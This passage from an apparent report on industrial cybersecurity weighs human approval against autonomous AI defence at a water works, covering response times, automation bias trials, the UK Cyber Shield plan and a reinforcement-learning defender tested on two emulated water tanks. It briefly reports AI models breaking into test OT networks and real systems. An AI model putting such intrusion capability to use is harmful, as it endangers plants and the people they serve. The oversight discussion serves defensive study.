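At the water works, an unfamiliar laptop sends a stop command to the pump's PLC. The software needs the plant engineer's approval before it can block the laptop. The daytime and night figures below are invented, and the daytime ones are repeated from the earlier example of a response with an AI assistant.

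| Step | Information available | Information missing | Minutes by day | Minutes at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alert | The laptop is new and sent a stop command | Whether anyone authorised it | 1 | 1 |
| SOC analyst reads the assistant's draft | Other devices the laptop has contacted | What a stopped pump means for the town | 5 | 5 |
| Analyst reaches the engineer | Nothing new | Everything the engineer knows | 10 | 45 |
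| Engineer decides | Tower level, standby pumps, planned work | How far the intruder has got | 15 | 30 |
| Someone applies the block and checks the pump | Whether the pump is running | Whether the intruder has another way in | 10 | 40 |
| Total | | | 41 | 121 |

Software causes very little of this delay. The research prototype in *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) took a median of 6.33 seconds to get from the first warning sign to an explained recommendation on the analyst's screen, and a language model spent 60% of that time writing the explanation. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) reports analysis in under a minute, and notes that human decisions and approval procedures typically take up most of the response time.

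At night, the analyst first has to find out who is on call. The engineer may be at home, unable to see the plant's screens, and the contractor who might own the laptop won't answer until morning. At a small utility, the person on call may also have to drive to the pumping station.

The two people on the phone may also barely know each other. *Helping IT and OT Defenders Collaborate* (2019) drew on interviews with IT and OT staff and found that the two groups seldom held regular meetings, used different vocabularies and communicated ad hoc. It concludes that security analysts need to know only how anomalous an OT system's behaviour is. That may be enough to raise an alarm, but an analyst who proposes a block also needs to know how it would affect the water supply.

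Several plants may need help at once. A coordinated cyberattack hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026 (Vicens, 2026, *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’*). If one analyst had to alert an engineer at each of 30 such utilities, and reaching each one took ten minutes, the last would hear about the attack after five hours.

### How fast attackers move

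Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cyber defence, has tested AI models as attackers in its laboratory in Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an isolated test network that imitated a factory, with hundreds of office and plant devices, real controllers and a robotic arm. The testers told the models where each section of the network began and ended, but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on OT. The models achieved all eight objectives. In one run, a model broke in at the edge of the network and took its first action in the control network just over 16 minutes later.

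Even if the first alert had come at the moment of the breach, the 41-minute daytime response would have finished about 25 minutes too late to keep the model out. But the 16-minute figure comes from a single run and covers only the time to get in. The rules required the models to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so the tests don't show how quickly they could have stopped production. Firewalls and other security tools also slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, which a real defender could have acted on.

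*Reimagining Cyber for a Faster Fight* (Medairy and Turner, 2026), an article in Booz Allen's magazine, reports that a simulated AI attacker took over an entire Windows office network in six minutes, while a traditional SOC took 45 minutes to get from the first alert to the incident commander's approval. The company did this research for a product that simulates such attackers. The two times may also have different starting points, because an attack can begin well before the first alert.

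Medairy and Turner cite figures on real intrusions from two other security companies. ReliaQuest found that attackers took 34 minutes to move from the first machine to others, and four minutes in the fastest case. Palo Alto Networks found that the fastest quarter of intruders were extracting data within 1.2 hours, down from 4.8 hours a year earlier. A 41-minute response would be too late to stop the typical spread in ReliaQuest's data but could still prevent a theft that takes 1.2 hours, while the two-hour night response would be too late for both.

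*Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* notes that ransomware may finish encrypting files in under five minutes, while more patient groups spread through a network over days. In Poland, the intruders connected to the second heat-and-power plant's PLCs four days before stopping them. An engineer would have had time to approve a block if anyone had noticed the connection.

### How late plants notice, and how long they can run by hand

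The SANS Institute's 2026 survey of 696 practitioners suggests that plants often lose far more time before the alert than after it. According to Zorz, organisations detected 41% of OT incidents within 24 hours, down from more than half in 2024 and 2025. The drop may be smaller, because the SANS Institute's *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (2025) gave the 2025 figure as "nearly half".

If a plant takes a day to notice an intruder, removing the 41-minute response would shorten the time from break-in to containment by less than 3%, so faster approval helps mainly with attacks the plant detects early.

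The same survey found that 34% of organisations had an OT incident in the past year. Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, puts the previous year's share at 22%, while Zorz says the share rose by a factor of 1.7, which would imply 20%. Of the incidents, 72% caused downtime, and the share of respondents reporting an effect on safety rose from 8% to 13%. Claroty's *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* says the survey had a commercial sponsor. Different people may also have answered each year.

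Only 15% of respondents said their critical processes could fully sustain safe production by hand, without central control, for more than 48 hours. Another 34% said they were partly capable, and 40% didn't know. Security leaders in a smaller sample were much more confident. All expected their plants to keep running through a complete compromise of the office network. Of these, 38% expected to run indefinitely while cut off from it, and 62% expected to run temporarily under manual control.

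These figures affect how much a plant needs human approval. If staff can run the pumps by hand, a mistaken block on the SCADA server is a nuisance, and the operator can accept the risk of letting software act quickly. If they can't, the same mistake may interrupt the water supply. But the 48-hour test is stricter than most blocks would require. A plant that could run by hand for only three hours would fail it, but could still keep running through a one-hour block.

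Few plants have prepared the people who would have to approve a defensive action. Leaders required IT security staff to attend 83% of their OT tabletop exercises, in which a team talks through an imagined incident, but required plant managers and front-line operators to attend only 58%. In the main survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create a severe operational risk. In such a plant, only one person may know what a particular block would do, and that person won't always be available.

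### How well people judge what they approve

A human reviewer who answers quickly may still be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that result. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, for instance by approving a block on a legitimate contractor. In an error of omission, the person misses something the software failed to flag.

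*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured both in a trial with 167 security analysts. Each analyst received 25 e-mails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without AI, a second saw the verdicts of Microsoft's AI agent and its reasons, and a third received the e-mails in the agent's order but saw no verdicts. The agent had judged the whole collection correctly, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts with plausible reasons.

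| E-mail | Agent's verdict | Judged malicious by analysts with AI | Judged malicious by analysts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 54% | 83% |

The AI hurt analysts' accuracy most when it wrongly cleared a malicious e-mail. Analysts who saw its verdict missed 46% of these e-mails, compared with 17% for analysts without AI. Each person judged only one such e-mail, so the comparison rests on about 50 answers per group, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

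Bono, who works at Microsoft, emphasises that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. They accepted false alarms about as often as colleagues without AI did, but both groups accepted about half of them. He also recommends letting the agent close the e-mails it considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with it anyway. His own figures weaken that advice, because if the agent missed 20 of 100 malicious e-mails, as in his less favourable scenario, analysts reviewing its verdicts would still catch about 11 of the 20.

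Suppose plant staff approved 88% of justified blocks and 54% of mistaken ones, the rates in the first two rows. At the earlier example plant's 1% precision, 100 proposed blocks would include one justified block and 99 mistaken ones. Staff would have an 88% chance of approving the justified block and would approve about 53 of the mistaken ones.

Whether such an error-prone check is worth having depends on what the software would block. With the invented costs from the earlier comparison, rejecting 46 mistaken blocks on a controller saves about €9.1 million, while the 12% chance of rejecting the justified one costs €0.6 million on average. For office laptops, the same rejections save only about €9,100 and still cost €0.6 million, so requiring approval would lose money even if it took no time. Approval does help for the controller, but the 53 mistaken stops that remain would cost more than the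 attack, so the operator shouldn't use this detector to propose stopping controllers.

An engineer who can phone the pumping station may judge better than an analyst reading an e-mail. Other experiments have also found weaker effects from AI advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that 18.2% of the general public followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 8.3% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 AI-assisted assessments by pathology experts. The experts switched to the AI's side of a diagnostic threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct judgement in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

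The setting probably explains part of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four used experts on tasks from their own work, whereas many of the others paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in. This suggests that engineers who approve actions in their own plant may be less prone to the bias, but Bono's analysts were also professionals doing a familiar task, and the AI still misled them.

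The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. If approving a block takes one tap but rejecting it means filling in a form, an engineer woken at 3 a.m. will probably approve it. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. The pathologists also made their own estimate first, which may be one reason they seldom gave up a correct one. Before showing its verdict, the software at the water works could ask the engineer whether anyone is due at the pumping station and whether the pump should be running.

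### Alarm fatigue and skill loss

False alarms can also lead people to ignore a tool altogether. In the earlier example of one harmless event a week and one attack every five years, a perfect anomaly detector raises 260 harmless alerts for each real one. If night is counted as eight hours, about 87 of those would come at night. An engineer woken that many times by a worn pump or a forgotten maintenance job has good reason to expect the next call to be harmless too.

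AI may replace the problem of false positives with one of missed attacks. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations. As the interviewees delegated more to language models, they worried less about false positives and more about attacks that staff would miss by relying too heavily on the models. Most rejected the models for core decisions such as incident analysis, but interviewees also described competitive pressure that left them little choice about adopting AI. Thurner and colleagues selected people who already used language models, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common these views are.

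People's ability to check the software may decline. *Toss If Perishable* (2026), a study of training in security operations centers, describes analysts who lose skills tied to a particular tool once they stop using it, and analysts who never learn to work without a playbook, a written procedure for each type of incident. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) traces the wider concern to the 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* and to later work on how automation can erode people's ability to catch what a machine misses. Neither source measures skill loss among people who approve AI actions in plants, so the size of the loss there is unknown.

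Staff shortages could make the problem worse. Muncaster reports that 33% of organisations in the SANS survey were deploying AI or automation to cope with possible shortages. If the software replaces junior analysts, fewer people will gain the experience they need to judge its proposals later. Similarly, an engineer who hasn't run the pumps by hand for years may be slow at it during an attack.

### What waiting costs and what it can prevent

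The case against waiting for approval is strongest at night and for actions that would do little harm if mistaken. An attacker who needs 16 minutes will be in the control network long before an engineer who needs two hours approves a response. Medairy and Turner call human decisions a bottleneck that adversaries exploit. Approval may not improve accuracy much either, if staff pass half of the mistaken blocks. Waiting also does more harm as more plants come under attack, because software can cut 30 links at once while an analyst makes one phone call at a time.

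The case for asking an engineer first is that the engineer may know things that network traffic doesn't show. Suppose the unfamiliar laptop belongs to a contractor who has stopped the pump because a colleague has her hands inside it. On the network, this looks exactly like an attack. Software could respond faster than an engineer, but if it blocked the laptop and restarted the pump, it could maim her. An engineer who knew about the repair would leave the pump off.

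Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, make a broader version of this argument. AI learns from past data, so it may act unpredictably in a crisis unlike anything in that data, and infrastructure is so interconnected that a small error can spread from one system to the next. They acknowledge that stress and information overload also impair human judgement, but argue that people can reinterpret a situation and improvise. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a research survey, similarly concludes that the evidence does not yet support fully autonomous decisions in security-critical SOC work.

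Both arguments can be right because they concern different actions. Nobody gets hurt if software disconnects a billing computer for an hour, and an engineer's knowledge of the pump adds little to that decision. Restarting the pump is a physical act, and CISA and its partners advise limiting such control when no human is in the loop. The hardest cases fall between these two actions, such as cutting the link between the SCADA server and the pumping station.

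### Approval in advance and blocks that expire

Medairy and Turner would keep people involved but have them make most decisions before an attack. Software would quarantine suspicious files on its own and revoke passwords after one person confirms. People would still make the high-risk decisions, following a script with defined triggers. A plant couldn't copy this list unchanged, because revoking a password is a moderate step in an office, but IEC 62443-3-3 does not allow a security tool to lock the account of the operator who runs the pumps.

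Advance approval also relies on what the engineer knew on the day she gave it. A rule from March that lets software cut off the main pumping station may be dangerous in July, when the standby pump is away for repair. She could let the software act only if the standby pump is available, the calendar shows no maintenance and the water level in the tower is above four metres, but someone would then have to keep the calendar accurate.

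Another possibility is to let the software act at once but only for a limited time. The limit has to be longer than people need to respond and shorter than the process can tolerate:

response time < time limit < time the process can tolerate

In the worst case, the block leaves the pump off for the tower in the earlier example, which has a surface of 50 square metres. At night the town draws half a cubic metre a minute, so the level falls by one centimetre a minute. If the level starts at five metres and must stay above three, the town can wait 200 minutes. If the draw is three times as high at the morning peak, the same drop takes about 67 minutes.

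| Time | Response (minutes) | Process can tolerate (minutes) | Possible time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 121 | 200 | 150 minutes |
| Daytime, normal demand | 41 | 200 | 100 minutes |
| Morning peak, day shift present | 41 | 67 | 55 minutes |
| Morning peak, before the day shift | 121 | 67 | None |

The last row is the dangerous one because demand has already risen but the engineer is still at home. During that hour, the software would have to leave the pump's connections alone or cut something the town doesn't need, such as the contractors' remote access. No time limit is suitable for a process that fails within seconds.

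The operator must also decide what happens if nobody responds before the block expires. Lifting it may let the intruder back in, but extending it may empty the tower. A block on remote access can stay until someone removes it, since the town can do without its contractors overnight. Even a block that takes seconds to lift can cause permanent damage, such as a spoiled batch of chemicals.

### A person on the loop

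Sharma and Pursiainen recommend a person on the loop for steady operation, but would require human approval for restoring service, where a mistake could do major harm. They would take people out of the loop entirely only for routine work and for reactions too fast for a person, such as balancing a power grid within milliseconds, and would require built-in safeguards in both cases.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a trial in a simulated SOC, where an AI assistant filtered routine alerts by itself and passed on the critical ones, but needed approval to restart a service. The share of false positives fell from 70% to 35%. The assistant received more autonomy as analysts came to trust it, which is risky because trust can grow without any improvement in accuracy.

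Supervising an AI is also difficult. The analysts in Bono's study had to give a verdict on every e-mail and still missed nearly half of the threats that the AI had wrongly cleared. A supervisor who doesn't have to give a verdict may miss more. Sharma and Pursiainen add that a continuous stream of alerts and advice can overload operators and delay their reactions.

Defenders can also try to slow the attacker down rather than speed up approval. Booz Allen proposes planting decoys, such as false passwords that lead an intruder to a fake service. Software watches how the intruder behaves there and then triggers containment, within limits that people have set. The company reports that this cut attackers' "coverage" by more than 95% in controlled tests, though it has a commercial interest in the result. Decoys would waste the intruder's time, and, as with the canary files in Poland, an alert from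 one is more likely to justify waking the engineer.

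## Autonomous defence agents: plans, experiments and objections

Approval in advance and blocks that expire still leave the main decisions to people. The British government wants to go further with Cyber Shield, a project to build AI agents that find and repair weaknesses and contain intruders with little human intervention. A senior official at the agency building it says organisations can't rely on agentic defence yet. The most detailed recent experiment on an industrial network used an imitation plant with two water tanks.

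### The plan for Cyber Shield

Anne Keast-Butler, director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, presented the idea in a May 2026 lecture. According to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*, the system should be working within five years and protect sectors such as energy, water and transport.

The NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, published details on 7 July. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*, the NCSC argues that AI has cut some attack tasks from weeks to minutes. It expects attackers to automate whole intrusions soon, which would overwhelm human defenders. It had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in real systems, according to SecurityWeek's *UK Government Rolls Out Agentic AI Defense Plan Alongside Industry Pledge* (2026).

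Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026) describes red agents, which look for weaknesses as an attacker would, and blue agents, which defend. At the water works, a red agent might discover that the pumping station's remote-access device still has its factory password, and a blue agent would change it. If agents at another utility caught an intruder, they would share the intruder's address so that the water works could block it in advance. Owners, government bodies or regulators would set limits on what the agents could do.

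The NCSC lists six capabilities that the shield needs. The last column of the table applies the levels of authority used throughout this report.

| Capability | What the agents would do | Authority needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable and explainable AI | Make significant changes to live systems, with the owner's authorisation | Act after approval, or alone within limits |
| Federated agents | Run national operations under each organisation's control; identify and trust one another | Depends on the operation |
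| Vulnerability discovery and mitigation | Find weaknesses and reduce them faster than people can | Observe to find, act to fix |
| Coordinated detection and response | Share findings between organisations and contain intruders | Act alone, if containment is to outpace a fast attack |
| National scanning | Search critical UK internet addresses for exposed weaknesses | Observe only |
| National mitigation | Automatically block known malicious domains and networks | Act alone, outside the plant |

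National scanning and blocking could start without any agent inside a control network. A mistaken national block could still cut off a pumping station that reports over a public network. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* says the agents would first find vulnerabilities and threats, then fix weaknesses automatically, and only later detect and contain breaches. Containment, the task most likely to interrupt a physical process, therefore comes late in the plan.

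The NCSC intends to test the first agents with defenders in government and critical sectors before moving to products that companies can sell widely. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) reported the funding in October. That month the NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026), part of its annual review, still described a programme "to build agentic detection, analysis and response".

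The NCSC also wants the shield to be sovereign, meaning under British control. Stan quotes a minister who says the country "cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". But CPO Magazine describes a project driven by frontier models and gives two American examples, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. If the shield used such models, a foreign company could change the agents' behaviour with an update. The joint guidance of December 2025 tells plants to keep a fallback that uses no AI, and a national system would need one for the same reason.

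### What the critics doubt

Michael Adjei of the security company Illumio doubts that the shield can work at machine speed, because the organisations it would protect have old equipment and patch slowly. This objection is especially strong for plants, where a red agent might find a flaw in a SCADA server within seconds, but the operator may have to wait months for an outage before repairing it. Adjei adds that infrastructure operators may struggle to pay for AI on this scale.

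Kevin Marriott of the cybersecurity firm Immersive asks who will deal with everything the agents find. If they reported 600 weaknesses at a utility whose staff could test and install ten fixes a month, the list would take five years to clear, and longer if further scans added to it.

Michael Jepson of CybaVerse says most breaches come from weak passwords, poor monitoring and wrong settings rather than sophisticated AI attacks. The Polish incident supports this, since the attackers got into the controllers at the wind and solar farms through a default account. The cases from summer 2026 in which AI models from four companies reached real systems during security tests also support it. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of those models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords.

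Jepson's point is a stronger objection to the later stages of Cyber Shield than to the first. A scanning agent could look for default accounts, and changing a password seldom requires an outage. He also thinks an AI agent wouldn't flag many of the failures that lead to breaches, because they lie in an organisation's procedures. An agent that finds a default account may not notice that nobody is responsible for removing such accounts when new equipment arrives.

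Pete Luban of AttackIQ expects the hardest part to be getting government and companies to share intelligence that others can trust and use. A utility that shares its findings also reveals its weaknesses. The receiving agents have to decide whether a report is true, and an attacker who planted a false one might cause hundreds of organisations to block a legitimate supplier.

All four critics work for security companies, so they have products to promote. But their concerns about old equipment and slow repairs match the official guidance on OT.

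### Why defenders can't simply copy attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, answered the more optimistic hopes for autonomous defence in a September 2026 NCSC post, *One does not simply defend agentically*. It opens with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political.

According to Martin, Chismon argues that AI suits attackers because they get a clear signal of success. An exploit works or it doesn't, and an automated tool can keep trying until one does. Defenders often lack that signal. If software blocks a connection and nothing bad happens, the block may have stopped an attack or only inconvenienced a contractor.

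Chismon's other reason is that defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A failed attack may cost the attacker nothing, while a bad firewall rule can cause the very disruption it was meant to prevent. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an attacker's attempts each succeed 10% of the time, and a defender's actions each break something important 10% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such event in 20 tries is the same for both:

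1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

This gives the attacker an 88% chance of getting in, but it gives the defender the same chance of causing an outage, even though nine out of ten of the defender's actions did no serious harm.

Chismon therefore concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it. Martin expects some board members to care little whether an attacker or their own defenders caused an outage, though they can reprimand only the defenders.

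The contrast is weaker in some cases. When the security software in Poland stopped the wiper from overwriting files, its success was easy to confirm. Attackers who need to stay hidden also risk raising an alert with each failed attempt. Martin adds that software makers have issued patches at record rates since June, while nobody has observed a comparable rise in attacks. The second part of Chismon's argument, about live systems, is harder to answer in a plant than in an office because the damage can be physical.

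The post proposes judging the risk of automating an action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies these criteria to two actions at the water works.

| Criterion | Isolate a billing computer | Cut the link between the SCADA server and the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | One computer | All commands to the station and readings from it |
| Impact | One person can't work | Operators lose view and control of the pump |
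| Criticality | Low | High |
| Predictability | Good | Depends on the tower's level and the town's demand |
| Reversibility | Restore the connection | Restoring the link is quick, refilling an empty tower is not |

By these criteria, software could reasonably isolate the billing computer on its own, but not the pumping station. Chismon suggests starting with still safer tasks, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), introduces joint work with the NCSC that includes hardening systems and improving threat detection. Much of that work could help a plant without giving an agent control over it.

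Chismon regards safe autonomous action as an unsolved research problem and warns organisations against waiting for agents to protect them. He does not oppose Cyber Shield, which his own agency is building. The NCSC has promised a research agenda on AI for cyber defence as part of Cyber Shield, and in October it also announced a new AI chapter in its book of research problems.

### From written rules to learned responses

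Researchers have been working on automatic responses to cyberattacks on industrial plants since well before today's language models. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) divides this work into systems that follow written rules and systems that learn.

In the older systems, experts decide in advance what the software should do. In 2018, for example, Murillo Piedrahita and colleagues worked with software-defined networking, in which a central program controls where the switches send traffic. Such a program can divert or drop a suspicious connection without anyone changing the wiring. Research on rule-based systems continues, and in 2025 Vaudey and colleagues published a method for changing firewall rules after an intrusion. The advantage of rule-based systems is that an engineer can read the rules, but somebody has to foresee each situation.

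Most of the newer systems use reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulated network, receives a penalty or reward after each one, and gradually learns to choose those that lead to good results. Le and Stadler cite work applying this method to industrial systems, published from 2019 onwards and mostly since 2023.

Much of that research gave the simulated defender an unrealistic advantage. In most of the studies based on a formal model, the defender could see what the attacker was doing and how far the attack had got. Such a defender gets no false positives, so the results are little guide to how it would perform in a plant where most alerts are harmless. Other researchers limited what the defender could see but did not explain how a real sensor would produce the information it received.

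Outside such simulations, agents have little authority. Vatankhah Barenji and Khoshgoftar found in 2025 that people still decide how to respond, and the 2026 reviews discussed earlier also favour caution. Only 5.0% of Takepoint Research's respondents were running an agent in production.

### An experiment with two water tanks

Le and Stadler, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tried to remove the defender's unrealistic advantage. They emulated a small plant by running working software copies of its computers and network on ordinary hardware. The plant had two operator screens, an engineering workstation, and two PLCs that controlled two simulated water tanks. The devices exchanged Modbus messages, and simulated staff produced ordinary background traffic.

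The attacker starts in the business network and tries to tamper with the tanks. To do so, it must discover one of the three supervisory computers, scan it, break into it and learn how it controls the PLCs. The defender never sees these stages. It only receives six packet counts every 30 seconds, taken from a copy of the traffic:

- the packets passing between sections of the network
- the packets between each of the three supervisory computers and the business network (three counts)
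- the packets between each of the two PLCs and the supervisory network (two counts)

These counts contain much less information than a commercial OT monitoring product extracts. They don't show which commands the packets carried or how full the tanks were.

After each interval, the defender can do nothing, reset one supervisory computer, reset one tank's process, or reset everything. A reset reboots the machine, changes its network address and replaces its passwords, which removes the attacker from it. The attacker keeps its foothold in the business network, so it can start again.

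The software needs a measure of success to learn from, and Le and Stadler supplied one by giving each condition and action a cost.

| Condition or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Attacker has scanned a computer | 0.2 per interval |
| Attacker has broken into it | 1.5 per interval |
| Attacker has learned how it controls the PLCs | 3.5 per interval |
| A tank is corrupted | 10 per interval |
| Defender resets a computer | 2 |
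| Defender resets a tank's process | 3 |
| Defender resets everything | 12 |

The goal is to keep the total penalty as low as possible over 100 intervals, or 50 minutes. This gives the defender the clear signal that Chismon says real defenders often lack, but the signal's usefulness depends on how well the penalties are chosen. With the penalties used here, resetting a tank lowers the expected total within one interval if the chance of corruption is above 30%. If the penalty for a reset were 30 instead of 3, as it might be where restarting a process ruins a batch of chemicals, even certain corruption would have to last more than three intervals to justify a reset.

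Le and Stadler then measured how many packets each type of attack produces. They ran attacks in the emulated plant for 40,000 intervals over 14 days, varying the attacker's tools and settings so that the same step didn't always look the same.

Even this was far too little data for the full problem. Their model has 7,500 possible states and seven defensive actions, or 52,500 combinations. Taking about 2,000 measurements of each would have required some 105 million intervals, or a century of recording. They therefore assumed that the packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at the time. This assumption made the problem manageable but ignores other influences, such as the burst of traffic when a computer restarts after a reset.

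### How the software estimates what it can't see

The defender has to work out the attacker's progress from these counts. It does this by belief tracking, which means keeping a running estimate of a hidden condition and correcting it with each new observation. The estimate consists of 500 guesses, each a complete description of what might be happening in the network. If 100 of the guesses have an intruder on the engineering workstation, the software puts the chance that one is there at 20%.

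A simpler case with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose the water works has one workstation, and an intruder is on it in 50 of the 500 guesses. In the attacker model, an intruder takes over a clean workstation in one in 45 intervals, and traffic is heavy in 60% of intervals with an intruder and 5% of those without. Traffic is heavy in the next 30-second interval.

| Step | Guesses with an intruder | Guesses without |
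|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 450 |
| Forecast: one clean guess in 45 changes | 60 | 440 |
| Weigh by how well each explains the heavy traffic | 60 × 0.60 = 36 | 440 × 0.05 = 22 |
| Draw 500 new guesses in proportion to the weights | 310 | 190 |

A single heavy interval raises the estimated chance of an intruder from 10% to 62%. For each possible state, the general rule is

new belief = (forecast × chance of the observation) / (sum of these products over all states)

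If the next interval is quiet, the same calculation lowers the estimate to about 42%. The estimate still reflects the earlier evidence, which a detector that judged each interval separately might discard at once.

An exact calculation would have to consider every possible move between 7,500 states, about 56 million pairs, after every interval. Using the 500 guesses takes much less computation but loses some accuracy. Le and Stadler also simplify the input to the decision-making part, giving it separate probabilities for each computer, each tank and the attacker's last action instead of a probability for every combination. A small neural network turns these into a choice to wait or reset.

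They trained the network with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how much the strategy can change in one update. Each training run covered 5 million simulated intervals, equivalent to almost five years in the plant. Training reached an effective strategy in about an hour on an ordinary laptop processor.

### How well it defended the tanks

Le and Stadler tested the strategy in the emulated plant against three kinds of attacker. One took the shortest route to the tanks, another explored the network first, and a third avoided recently reset machines and changed its path. They ran 20 trials of 50 minutes against each attacker.

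They compared the costs with a baseline that used the same learning method but could see the attacker's every move. Against all three attackers, the belief-tracking defender came close to this baseline. It also did better than two versions without belief tracking, one that used only the latest set of counts and one that used the latest four. In simulation it consistently beat a simple rule that reset a component once its expected cost passed a threshold.

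This is an advance on research in which the defender could see everything, because it shows that a defender can make good decisions from six crude traffic counts in at least one small network. The belief-tracking defender did somewhat worse in the emulated plant than in the simulator where it had trained. Le and Stadler expected this because the simulator is less realistic, and the gap would probably be wider in a real plant.

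An operator would also want to know how often the software reset a healthy machine. The results don't show this, because they combine damage from attacks and disruption from resets into one total. The software's closeness to the fully informed baseline doesn't show it either, because the baseline had learned to minimise the same total.

A deeper limitation is the attacker model, which the software uses both to make forecasts and to interpret traffic. In the workstation example, a real intruder might work so quietly that traffic stays normal. The model gives a quiet interval a 40% probability with an intruder and 95% without one. After the forecast, the weights are 60 × 0.40 = 24 for an intruder and 440 × 0.95 = 418 for no intruder. The software's estimate of the chance of an intruder drops from 10% to about 5% even though the intruder is still there, and further quiet intervals reinforce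 the mistake.

The attackers in the tests followed the same three strategies as those in training, and none is described as hiding in normal traffic. Even the adaptive attacker changed only which machines it targeted. Le and Stadler say they did not study whether the defence strategy would work against other attacks, in another plant or with a different configuration. They also assumed that every action takes effect at once, but restarting a real PLC and its process takes time. They have not yet accounted for operational safety, and plan to do so on an industrial testbed with a partner company.

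### What plants would need first

In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition, an American industry group, called for government help in closing the gap between such experiments and working plants. Its paper, *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure sectors, government and cybersecurity. It makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration on enabling AI defences in OT, strengthening basic security and improving resilience when systems fail.

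That combination answers some of Cyber Shield's critics, since an agent is less dangerous in a plant that has removed its default passwords and can operate manually. But the roundtables gathered opinions, which can't show that AI defence works. American law does little to stop operators from letting software block connections, so lifting bans would achieve less than helping operators with the tests and standards they lack.

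Realistic testing has made some progress. An emulated plant lets researchers attack the same system repeatedly without harming anyone. Even if none of the 20 runs against one KTH attacker had contained a serious mistake, the true share of runs with one could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to about 1% would require 300 runs without a serious mistake. Those runs would take only ten days, but they would all test the same two tanks and the same attacker. Nobody yet knows how well such results apply to a working plant with a human opponent.

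British officials are also paying for tests of AI agents in general. Computing & Business' *UK national security fund backs Conscium pilot to test AI agents* (2026) describes a pilot that will test agents with simulated colleagues and adversaries before deployment. Simulated colleagues could be useful for testing agents that defend plants, which have to tell a contractor's odd but legitimate request from an intruder's. The pilot was announced on 2 December and has not yet shown whether agents that pass such a test behave well in use.

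A plant would also need a safe action set, a list of actions that can't endanger the process under current conditions. Like the time limits on blocks, the water works' list would have to change with the hour and the town's demand. In the KTH experiment, software learned to choose among seven fixed actions. It could not adjust the list to the state of the process, because it had only an estimate of whether a tank was working or corrupted and no data on how much water was in it. It is not yet known how well the software would perform once engineers had removed the unsafe resets.

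Resets can also destroy evidence, a risk that the cost table leaves out. In Poland, resetting the PLCs erased the logs that investigators needed. An agent trained on the KTH costs would not be rewarded for saving the logs first.

Assurance means giving an independent person enough evidence to accept that a system is safe for its purpose. Le and Stadler have published their code and a precise model, so others can check their work. An optimal strategy exists for their model, but the software only approximates it, and they measured the quality of the approximation in tests rather than proving it. The belief estimates partly explain a decision, for example that the software reset a workstation because it estimated a 62% chance of an intruder. An engineer would still have to trust the attacker model used to calculate that estimate.

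Changes to the plant would make assurance harder to maintain. A new PLC could alter the normal packet counts, and the operator would probably need to update the emulated copy, collect fresh attack data and retrain the agent. Fourteen days of recording is manageable for two tanks, but a utility with hundreds of sites might make changes faster than it could test them. Operators also lack an accepted pass mark, because most international AI standards were written for IT.

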